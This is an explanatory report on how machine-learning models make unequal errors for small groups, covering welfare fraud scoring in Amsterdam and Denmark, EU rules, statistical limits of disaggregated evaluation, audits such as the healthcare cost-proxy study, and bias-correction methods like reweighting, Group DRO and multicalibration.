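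Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the problems could not be fixed. Correcting for nationality might leave a bias against migrant women, and correcting that might leave one against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such biases would be hard to detect, because dividing 1,600 applications by five yes-or-no characteristics gives 32 groups with an average of 50 people. If the model wrongly flags 10%, that is an average of five people per group, too few to show whether it treats the groups equally. The same problem applies to caseworkers' decisions, so it is more a reason not to claim that a model is fair than a reason to prefer caseworkers.

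In March 2022 the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, advised the city to stop the project because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and analysing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other inputs in response but continued. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, says it had always regarded the existing caseworker system as discriminatory too.

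Judging by the published pilot results, the council was right about this model. The city had predicted that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, which would have been a serious argument for it. But if the model was no better than caseworkers at finding problems, it offered little benefit to justify the intrusion. The broader aim of catching mistakes before they become debts is easier to defend. A reliable model might have helped with that, but the city could also help people complete their forms.

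De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive from such a model would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. Safeguards may do little to gain claimants' trust. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, offering benefit recipients a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

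### European rules

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers systems that rate people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics when the rating leads to unjustified harm or to harm in an unrelated context. Amnesty International argues that UDK's models fall under the ban because they use data collected for other purposes to rate people's trustworthiness. UDK replies that its checks have a clear purpose and are proportionate. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, reported in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it completed its first inspections under the Act's bans in September 2026, but its announcement does not settle this dispute.

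Even if the ban does not apply, the Act classes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, as it does credit scoring. According to Amnesty International, the duties for high-risk systems will apply to the Danish models from 2 August 2030, but a new system would have to comply sooner.

Other EU laws already apply. The Race Equality Directive covers social security and prohibits indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, so flagging extended families could breach it unless the agency can justify the practice. It does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, so the use of citizenship in Model Abroad is harder to challenge under it unless citizenship acts as a proxy for ethnic origin. The data protection limits on automated decisions, which can cover credit scores, also apply, but an agency can argue that its staff decide each case.

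Denmark may soon make such systems easier to introduce. Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) reports on a draft law that would let public bodies use AI more freely to process people's data and support casework. Critics say the draft does not specify clearly enough how officials must keep control.

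## How errors for small groups are found

Testers usually look for these errors with disaggregated evaluation, which reports a model's mistakes separately for each group. They need enough people in every group and must know each person's group and true outcome. In most of the cases above, at least one of these was missing.

### Too few people

Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of the people in a test. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, extends about this far on each side of a rate p measured on n people:

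1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

If a model's measured error rate is 10%, the 95% margin of error is 0.8 percentage points with 5,000 people, giving an interval of 9.2% to 10.8%. With 50 people it is 8.3 points, giving 1.7% to 18.3%. Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 4.3% to 21.4%. A tester who finds a 10% error rate among 50 members of a minority, and the same rate among everyone else, can't tell whether the model's true error rate for the minority is lower or twice as high.

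The sample for measuring missed cases is often smaller than it seems. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that only people who have a disease can be missed cases. If 10% of patients have it, a tester needs 500 patients to get 50 cases.

Combining categories, as the National Physical Laboratory did with ethnicity and sex, shrinks the samples further. Suppose a test includes 10,000 people, of whom 4% belong to an ethnic minority, half are women, 20% are over 65 and 15% are disabled. If these characteristics are unrelated, the test includes 400 people from the minority, of whom 200 are women, 40 are women over 65, and 6 are disabled women over 65.

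*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be before a test can show unequal treatment. If a model refuses 30% of all applicants, it must refuse at least 6 members of a group of 10 for the difference to be statistically significant. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, even a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. The chance that a model without bias would refuse all 35 is 0.9^35, or about 2.5%.

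Many testers use a fixed limit instead, such as a difference of 10 percentage points, whatever the size of the group. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data at random 20 times. For one small group, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while their own test never did. For a large group in census data, the fixed limit missed a difference that was small but too consistent to be chance.

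Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level and the model treats them all equally, at least one will still seem to have a gap about 87% of the time. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. For a group of 50 people and a normal error rate of 10%, a gap must be about 8 percentage points to be significant in a single test, but about 14 after correcting for 40 tests.

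Finding no significant gap in a small group is therefore weak evidence of fairness. In simulations in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a method detected the same planted gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling such groups "unresolved" and looking at other evidence, such as the model's inputs and how it reaches its decisions. For example, Finland's tribunal could see without error rates that Svea's scorecard gave men fewer points than women. Some evaluation software, including *meval* (2025), lets testers set a minimum group size, which keeps unreliable figures out of the results but also excludes the smallest groups.

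### When equal scores are the wrong test

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model usually performs differently across groups, because the groups themselves differ. A performance gap between groups therefore does not prove that a model is unfair, even with unlimited data.

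Suppose that 10% of people with a normal blood test have a disease and 60% of people with a high result have it, whatever their group. The most accurate rule is to flag everyone with a high result. It is wrong about 10% of the people with normal results and 40% of the people with high ones. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have high results, the error rates are

A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

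B: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%

No rule based on this blood test could do better for B, so a developer could equalise the rates only by making more mistakes in A.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which differences between populations lead to which gaps. The table gives their four simplest cases, with illustrative examples, for a model that does not use group membership.

| What differs between the groups | Example | Would knowing the group improve the best model? | What can explain a gap in performance |
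|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | One group is older, but risk at each age is the same | No | The mix of inputs |
| The risk for the same inputs | The same HbA1c reading means different things | Yes | Neither the inputs nor the outcome alone |
| How common the condition is | A disease has the same symptoms but is more common in one group | Yes | How common the condition is |
| How the condition appears | A rash is harder to see on dark skin | Yes | Neither the inputs nor the outcome alone |

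They recommend adding a *controlled evaluation* to the usual table. The tester weights the population so that its mix of blood test results matches group B's, then recalculates the error rate. In the example, this gives 28%. If B's actual rate is also 28%, the mix of results explains the gap. If it is 35%, the remaining 7 points need another explanation, such as the same result meaning something different in B.

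A controlled evaluation can also make a bad model look acceptable. A rule that flags nobody has an error rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B. Reweighting the population to match B also gives 40%, so the gap seems fully explained even though the rule is useless. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A tester should therefore check whether a better model exists before accepting that a group is harder to predict.

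In tests of the method on American census data, knowing people's race or ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, and differences in the inputs generally did not explain the gaps between groups. Differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps when the task was to predict income. These results depend on the data representing the people on whom the model will be used. If sick people without a doctor never enter the records, neither kind of evaluation can be trusted unless the tester knows how the records leave people out.

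### Groups that nobody named

The methods described so far require someone to choose the groups in advance. Automated subgroup discovery searches for groups nobody listed, such as the hospital patients for whom the models with the best average results performed worst.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried this on 223,228 chest X-rays. They first trained a classifier to recognise an enlarged heart. A second model, trained on ordinary pictures and text, converted each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering program then sorted one set of X-rays into groups with similar appearances and classifier scores. Finally, the researchers assigned 22,281 other X-rays to these groups, measured the classifier's errors in each, and checked which recorded characteristics were unusually common there.

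The program found 15 groups. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded traits such as age, sex, race and other illnesses. The share of enlarged hearts it detected ranged from 10% to 98% across the program's groups and from 39% to 60% across the groups defined by recorded traits. The program's groups differed mainly in how staff had taken the X-ray and whether it showed medical devices. Most were only weakly related to race and sex, and some didn't match anything in the records.

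The range from 10% to 98% results partly from the method. The clustering used the classifier's own scores, so it tended to group high-scoring images together. If one group contained exactly the images that the classifier flagged, its detection rate would be 100% and the rate for the remaining images would be 0%, however good the classifier was. The worst group came close to this, as the classifier found 98% of its enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of its images without one. This was also the only group whose AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, differed significantly from that of the images outside the group.

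A test with a known answer is more convincing. Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks, a bright line and a hospital tag, mostly to X-rays of patients with the condition. Without any information about the marks, the program sorted the images into those with neither mark, only the line, only the tag, or both. Among the real X-rays, many in the second-worst group showed pacemakers, which gives doctors a specific cause to investigate.

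A search for the group with the most errors will always find one, even if the model is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a program divides 1,000 people at random into 20 groups of 50, and the true error rate is 10% for all of them. There is a 70% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 18% or more. Testing that group again on the same 1,000 people would seem to confirm the higher rate. On new people, its error rate would probably fall back to around 10%.

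Bissoto and colleagues guarded against this by finding the groups in one set of images and testing them in another, with a Bonferroni correction. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that careless grouping can also produce a high error rate, and proposes a further check. If pacemakers really cause a model's errors, for example, those errors should become steadily more common as images more closely match the description "has a pacemaker".

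### Errors far from the norm

Subgroup discovery looks for people who resemble one another, and Treviranus argued that disabled people often don't. Outlier-based auditing avoids this problem by checking whether a model makes more errors for unusual people, whatever makes them unusual. The simplest version would measure each person's distance from the centre of the data and compare error rates for people near the centre and far from it. *Centering the Margins* (2023) used a related method, the Local Outlier Factor, which marks points whose surroundings are emptier than their neighbours'.

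The paper tested programs that detect abusive online comments. Annotators had recorded which of 24 demographic groups each of 20,589 comments mentioned, so the data describe the people discussed, not the writers. The method marked the 5% of comments with the most unusual combinations of groups. These outliers mentioned 3.7 groups on average, against 1.5 for the rest, and included more than half of the comments about Hinduism, bisexuality or physical disability.

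Perspective, a set of models from the company Jigsaw, had an average squared error 30% to 70% higher on the outliers, depending on the type of abuse. The error was 14% higher for a second classifier and 2% lower for a third. When the researchers identified outliers by unusual wording instead, which requires no demographic labels, every model had higher errors on them.

Pooling rare combinations gives a tester about 1,000 comments instead of a handful for each combination. But the outliers were also more abusive, and their identity-attack scores were 86% higher. If abusive comments are harder to score, the gap may come from the mix of comments rather than the rarity of the groups. Controlled evaluation is meant to separate these two causes. A high error rate among outliers also does not show which outliers the model gets wrong.

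### Auditing without recorded ethnicity

Many organisations do not know the ethnicity of the people they assess. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a formula to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Apart from a small adjustment, the formula multiplied a number based on type of education by a number based on age and distance from the parents' home. A 17-year-old on a basic vocational course who lived 500 metres from their parents scored 1.2 × 100 = 120, or very high risk. A 21-year-old university student who lived 30 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 20 = 16, or very low risk.

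The formula did not include ethnicity, but in 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a clustering program could have revealed the problem without data on individuals' backgrounds. The program started with all 214,599 students scored in 2014 and repeatedly split the group in which the high-risk label varied most. The researchers used 80% of the data to find groups and the rest to test the differences between them.

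The program found three groups, in which 50%, 19% and 3% of students had a high-risk label. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had counted students by background for each combination of education, age and distance. From these counts, Holstege and colleagues estimated that 41%, 17% and 10% of the students in the three groups had a non-European migration background.

The clustering contributed less than this match suggests. It used the same three inputs as DUO's formula, so it was almost certain to find the students with high scores. The formula already showed that vocational students living near their parents scored highest, and the link to ethnicity came from the national statistics. The audit also did not measure which students were wrongly labelled high-risk, only which students received the label, because DUO knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students.

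Another approach is to infer each person's ethnicity from their surname and address, as Blattner and Nelson did for credit applicants. Suppose that 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then

(40 ÷ 60) × 3 = 2 to 1

or 67%. An auditor can assign the applicant to the likelier group, or count them as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one.

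Mistakes in these labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model's true error rate is 20% for Black people and 10% for white people. If 70% of the people labelled Black are Black, and 95% of those labelled white are white, the audit will find

labelled Black: 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 10% = 17%

labelled white: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 10% = 10.5%

The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.5. But this assumes the labelling mistakes are random. The method is most likely to miss Black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If they are richer and the model makes fewer errors for them, the audit may overstate the gap instead. The method also works badly for people who have taken a spouse's surname, people of mixed descent, and minorities whose surnames and neighbourhoods resemble the majority's.

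Asking people directly gives better labels, but it creates a list of their ethnic origins that someone could steal or misuse. EU data protection law therefore restricts collecting such data. The AI Act allows an exception when the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it remains unclear how the two laws fit together. Inferring people's ethnic origins also raises privacy problems, because it labels them without their knowledge and sometimes wrongly. National statistics protect individuals better but give less information about small groups. Statistics Netherlands rounded its counts to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups of fewer than ten people.

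### When the recorded outcome is wrong

A table of errors by group can look perfect if the recorded outcomes are wrong in the same way as the model's predictions, as with the chest X-ray labels and the arrest records. The best-known example is the healthcare algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need.

American hospitals and insurers use such algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra help from nurses and more appointments to people with complex health problems. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for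 the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The algorithm's scores corresponded to similar costs for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A standard audit would have found the algorithm well calibrated for both groups.

The researchers then compared the scores with measures of illness. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

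This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm correctly predicted that Black patients would cost less, and the hospital took this to mean they needed less help.

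The researchers trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the outcome to predict, to see how much that choice mattered. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated as highest risk.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
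| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model better at finding illness and somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the original algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

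Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions over white patients with the same scores fell by 84%.

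More representative data would not have fixed the original algorithm. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, and the records accurately showed that their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. With ten times as many Black patients in the training data, the algorithm would have predicted those lower costs more precisely and still ranked these patients too low.

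## How the errors are corrected, and how well the methods work

When a model does badly for some group, its developer can change the training data, the training method, the scores or the threshold, or leave some decisions to a person. Who gains and who loses depends on the method. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people for a disease, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority, and these numbers turn out to be sick:

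| Test result | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 of 500 (5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 29 of 540 (5%) |
| Middle | 50 of 250 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 70 of 290 (24%) |
| High | 105 of 150 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 121 of 170 (71%) |

A model that ignores group membership gives each person the risk in the last column. The clinic follows up anyone with a risk of at least 30%, which means only people with a high result. It finds 105 of the 180 sick majority members (58%) but only 16 of the 40 sick minority members (40%).

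### More data from the missing group

The obvious remedy is to collect more records from the minority. If the clinic adds 800 with the same pattern of results, both groups have 900 records, and the estimated risk for a middle result rises from 24% to

(50 + 180) ÷ (250 + 360) ≈ 38%

The clinic now follows up everyone with a middle result. In the original 1,000 people, that includes the 20 sick minority members it used to miss, but also 200 healthy majority members, because the model still gives both groups the same score.

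The new records are more useful if the model can take group membership into account. If 20 of 40 minority members with a middle result are sick, the true risk for that group could be between about 35% and 65%. With 180 sick out of 360, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%. But collecting records from a small group is slow and expensive, and more records don't help if the measurements or labels are wrong, as with the oximeters and the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need.

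### Reweighting

Reweighting imitates a larger sample by making each minority record count for more. If each one counts nine times, the clinic's model estimates the same 38% as it would with 800 new records, though the minority's part of that estimate still comes from 40 people. A related method, resampling, draws equally from each group in every batch of training data. Both replace the average loss over all people with the average over the k groups:

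(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k) ÷ k

The developer needs to know people's groups during training but not when the model is in use.

Another version sets the weights by outcome as well as group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, gives the formula for group a and outcome y:

weight = P(a) × P(y) ÷ P(a, y)

After this weighting, the outcome is equally common in every group. Amsterdam's Smart Check used weights with a similar aim. At the clinic they would backfire, because the disease is twice as common in the minority (40%) as in the majority (20%). Each sick minority member would count as

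(0.10 × 0.22) ÷ 0.04 = 0.55

of a person, and each healthy one as 1.3. The estimated risk for a middle result would fall from 24% to 23%, even further below the minority's true 50%.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) also found in simulations that reweighting could shift errors onto smaller groups in which the condition was more common. It adds that reweighting may instead correct an error when doctors have underdiagnosed the condition in a group. A developer therefore needs to know whether a difference in recorded rates is real before choosing the weights.

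### Separate thresholds and separate models

The clinic could also leave the scores alone and lower the threshold for following up minority members from 30% to 20%. It would then find 20 more sick minority members and give 20 healthy ones a false alarm, with no change for the majority. To do this, the clinic must know each patient's group when it decides. The scores also remain wrong, so a doctor would still read "24%" for a minority patient whose risk is 50%. And if a score barely distinguishes sick members of a group from healthy ones, no threshold will work well for them.

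A separate model for the minority would estimate risks of 10%, 50% and 80%. These are right on average, but the last figure comes from only 20 people and the true risk could be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the shared model's estimate of 71% might be closer. A neural network allows a compromise in which all groups share most of the layers and each group has its own final layer. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests this method among others.

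A single model can also take group membership as an input, provided it can learn different patterns for different groups. In tests by Pfohl and colleagues, models given group membership were calibrated for every group, while models without it were miscalibrated whenever the same inputs meant a different risk in different groups, as in the clinic example.

### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training changes what the training program tries to minimise. Instead of the average loss, it looks for the weights θ that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

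minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

In the earlier chest X-ray example, ordinary training did not make a change that would have cut the minority's loss from 0.60 to 0.30 but raised everyone else's from 0.30 to 0.32. Worst-group training makes this change because it lowers the largest group loss from 0.60 to 0.32.

The usual algorithm, Group DRO, calculates each group's loss on every batch and shifts weight towards the groups with high losses. A common rule multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's loss and η sets the step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 1, two groups that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.60 and 0.30 move to weights of 57% and 43%. In practice, η is much smaller.

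Group DRO requires group labels for the training data. *AIA²* (2026) describes an alternative called Just Train Twice, which trains an ordinary model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model in which those examples count for more. This method still needs a small group-labelled dataset to choose its settings. It can also go wrong when the outcome labels are unreliable. If the first model correctly classifies a healthy person who was mislabelled as sick, the method treats this as an error and gives that example extra weight in the second model.

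Worst-group training typically fails when one group is harder to predict than the others. If blurred ultrasound images keep a group's loss above 0.5 however the model is trained, the training will keep giving weight to that group at the expense of the others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO usually raised average accuracy across groups, but that gains for minority groups sometimes came with lower accuracy for the majority. Some researchers therefore aim for "fairness without harm", which *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes as narrowing the gaps between groups without materially worsening performance for any of them.

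### Multicalibration and its patches

Ordinary calibration requires that about 24% of all people with a score of 24% are sick. *Multicalibration*, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires this within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. For a prediction f(x), an outcome y and a function h(x) that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the average error at each score r should be close to zero:

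E[h(x) × (f(x) − y) | f(x) = r] ≈ 0

The standard algorithm alternates between audits and patches. The audit compares the predicted and observed risk for every combination of group and score. At the clinic, minority members with a score of 24% have a true risk of 50%, so the patch adds 26 points to each of their scores. The audit then repeats until no remaining gap is larger than some tolerance. The program stores the patches as a list and applies them in the same order to new people, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) explains.

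The loop has to end, because each patch reduces the average squared error by the share of people affected times the square of the gap. For the first patch this is

0.04 × 0.26² ≈ 0.0027

and the squared error cannot fall below zero.

These are the clinic's results for the same 1,000 people:

| Method | Sick majority members found (of 180) | Healthy majority members flagged (of 720) | Sick minority members found (of 40) | Healthy minority members flagged (of 60) |
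|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 105 | 45 | 16 | 4 |
| Reweighting (equal groups) | 155 | 245 | 36 | 24 |
| Separate threshold | 105 | 45 | 36 | 24 |
| One multicalibration patch | 105 | 45 | 36 | 24 |

Reweighting has the same effect here as lowering the threshold for everyone. It helps 50 sick majority members and 20 sick minority members, but it also gives 200 healthy majority members a false alarm. The separate threshold and the patch lead to the same decisions, but the patch also corrects the score, so it would still work if the clinic later raised its threshold to 40%.

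A patch can hide differences within a group. Suppose the 40 minority members with a middle result are 20 women, of whom 14 are sick, and 20 men, of whom 6 are sick. After the patch, all of them have a score of 50%, which is 20 points too low for the women and 20 too high for the men. The audit will detect this only if someone has set it up to check minority women. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only groups specified beforehand or picked out by the audit. Tests of one leading program used at most three characteristics, which gave about 14 to 28 combinations. No audit could check every possible group, because one of them consists of everyone the model got wrong.

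Multicalibration also requires a lot of data. For the original algorithm, the number of people needed to guarantee the result grows with 1/α⁴, where α is the tolerated error, so halving α takes 16 times as much data. With the best method known in theory, halving α would take 8 times as much.

### Referring unusual cases to a person

Developers can also send the cases with the most uncertain predictions, or with data farthest from the training data, to a professional. This method does not require group labels, but it does require enough staff. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studies how to divide cases between a model and clinicians who can take only a limited number.

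The benefit depends on how accurate the professional is for the people referred. Suppose the clinic refers 45 majority and 40 minority members, and its model would misclassify about 30% of each group. If the doctor misclassifies about 10% of the majority members and 35% of the minority members, total errors fall from about 26 to 19, but errors about minority members rise from 12 to 14. This could easily happen, since the caseworkers in Amsterdam and the prison staff in Canada also treated groups unequally.

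Referring a model's uncertain cases to a professional will miss some unusual people, because a model can be confidently wrong. When developers gave Treviranus's intersection models more data about wheelchair users, the models became more confident in the decision that would have led a vehicle to run over her friend. Measuring how far her friend's case was from the training data might have caught the error, which a confidence measure would have missed.

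### The 2023 benchmark

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 of these methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. In the main comparison the methods had no group labels, so those that need groups used the classes instead, such as sick and healthy. The worst group's accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was 59.9% with ordinary training, 63.6% with reweighting, 64.5% with Group DRO and 60.1% with Just Train Twice. The best method, at 66.2%, retrained only the last layer of the network on balanced data.

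The gains varied widely between datasets. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7% on the Stanford chest X-rays, but lowered it from 68.6% to 67.4% on the Boston X-rays. Without the Stanford data, Group DRO's average advantage would shrink from 4.6 points to 2.0. The methods helped when a model had learned a false clue or when one class was rare. They did little when the only problem was that a group had few training examples, and nothing when it had none. Yang says in Nadis's *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment* that, for this last problem, "we don't yet know how to address that".

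Higher accuracy for the worst group also tended to come with lower precision: a smaller share of the people the model flagged had the condition. At the clinic, reweighting likewise cuts precision for the majority from 70% to 39%.

Two less demanding measures worked well. Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep one. Choosing the version with the best overall accuracy lowered accuracy for the worst group by an average of 15 points compared with the ideal choice. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class lowered it by only 1.8 points and required no group labels. Networks first trained on larger and more varied image collections also did consistently better for the worst group.

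### When multicalibration helps

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found a weaker case for multicalibration than the theory had suggested. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, they ran two patching algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tables of data about people, on subjects such as income and credit. Patching did not significantly improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks, which were already fairly well calibrated for most groups.

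Patching helped models that were badly calibrated to begin with, but a simpler method, *isotonic regression*, often did nearly as well. It fits one rising curve from scores to observed frequencies and ignores groups. On a survey of medical care, the original patching algorithm cut a basic model's calibration error in the worst group from 0.29 to 0.10, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.12. The patched model was right 83.5% of the time, but a model that predicted the outcome for nobody would have been right about 83% of the time, because only about 17% of the people surveyed had it. Good calibration in every group evidently does not ensure that a model can identify which individuals have the outcome.

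Patching requires data that the model has not trained on, which leaves less for training. On a set of mortgage applications, holding back 40% of the training data gave the best calibration for the worst-calibrated group but lowered overall accuracy by about 2%. Patching did better on large collections of images and text, where it improved the worst group's calibration in five of six cases. In one of those five, the calibration error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

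Later results are more favourable. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also reports that ordinary models are sometimes already calibrated for groups, but found that further correction generally reduced the error. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The developer lists characteristics such as age and country but does not have to define groups. In each round, a set of decision trees receives those characteristics and the previous prediction, and learns to correct the remaining errors. The program stops when the corrections no longer improve predictions on separate data.

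Across 11 datasets, MCGrad cut the worst group's calibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 1% for the original patching algorithm. Dataset size seems to explain much of the contrast with the 2024 study. The reduction was 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people, but only about 3% on the medical survey of 11,000 people and 4% on a credit dataset of 30,000. In live tests at Meta, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with MCGrad than with a standard calibration method. These tests measured overall performance, so they do not show whether protected groups benefited.

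In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) proved that methods like MCGrad can achieve multicalibration without rounding the scores at every iteration, a step that makes the older algorithm sensitive to its settings. These methods still need data, and the two researchers still ask whether multicalibration is worth giving up training data for.

### Correcting for the wrong groups

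When developers see a gap between groups, they usually apply a correction to those groups. Alloula and colleagues showed that this can be the wrong choice. A chest X-ray model had worked better for one sex, and balancing the numbers of men and women did not help. Other researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and heart monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women. When they balanced the test images for drains and wires, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

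The experiment recreated this situation with known causes. In one version, a model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the team selected the training images so that a pacemaker went with the diagnosis in 87.5% of them. The link held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. Out of 1,000 such images, 500 show each sex:

| | Follow the false clue | Contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| First sex | 475 | 25 |
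| Second sex | 400 | 100 |

A model that uses pacemakers as a clue to the diagnosis will do worse for the second sex. Balancing the data by sex doesn't fix this, because there are already 500 images of each sex. The weights stay the same, and the model keeps using the clue. If a developer instead groups the images by pacemaker and diagnosis together, the 125 images that contradict the clue count four times each and the other 875 count 0.57 times each. Each set then has a total weight of 500, so the clue is right only half the time.

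The team tried four correction methods with up to 15 ways of grouping the data. They trained 306 models on X-rays, handwritten digits, photographs of faces and online comments, and tested them on data in which the false clue no longer worked. The table shows the average results of Group DRO and resampling for the two groups that showed the original gap. In the X-ray version, these are male and female patients.

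| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups with the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| False clue and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three characteristics | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Correcting for the two groups with the gap therefore helped them no more than correcting for random groups. In this table, the difference from no correction is small enough to be due to chance. But across all four methods, *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* reports that correcting for these two groups lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, with a largest drop in AUC of 0.14. Correcting for the right groups raised AUC by up to about 0.07.

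A grouping worked better the more closely reweighting by it made the training data resemble the unbiased test data. The team measured the difference between the two datasets with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.527 before correction, and balancing by sex did not change it. Balancing by false clue and diagnosis reduced it to 0.113, and balancing by all three characteristics reduced it to zero. The divergence correlated strongly with performance (0.73 to 0.97).

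Dividing the right groups into smaller ones made no significant difference. The two reweighting methods still beat the uncorrected model when many group labels were wrong, though their performance fell once more than 10% were wrong. Just Train Twice also depended on the choice of groups, because it uses them to tune its settings.

The results apply to only one kind of bias, a false clue that disappears when the model is in use. Grouping by ethnicity or sex may still be useful when the same input means different things in different groups, as at the clinic. Developers of real models rarely know the cause of a bias in advance, and may not have recorded who had a pacemaker. Alloula and colleagues advise them to look for the cause before correcting anything, and to leave the model alone if they have no idea whether the available groups are related to the problem.

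### Results from 2026

Newer tests have mostly confirmed that corrections are unreliable. *FairSelect* (2026) tried methods alone and in combination on simulated and real clinical data. Only a minority of single-method runs made the model fairer, and many did nothing or widened the gaps. Combinations did better on average, and some kept or improved the model's accuracy. The best of many combinations needs a second test on new data, as in the search for less discriminatory credit models.

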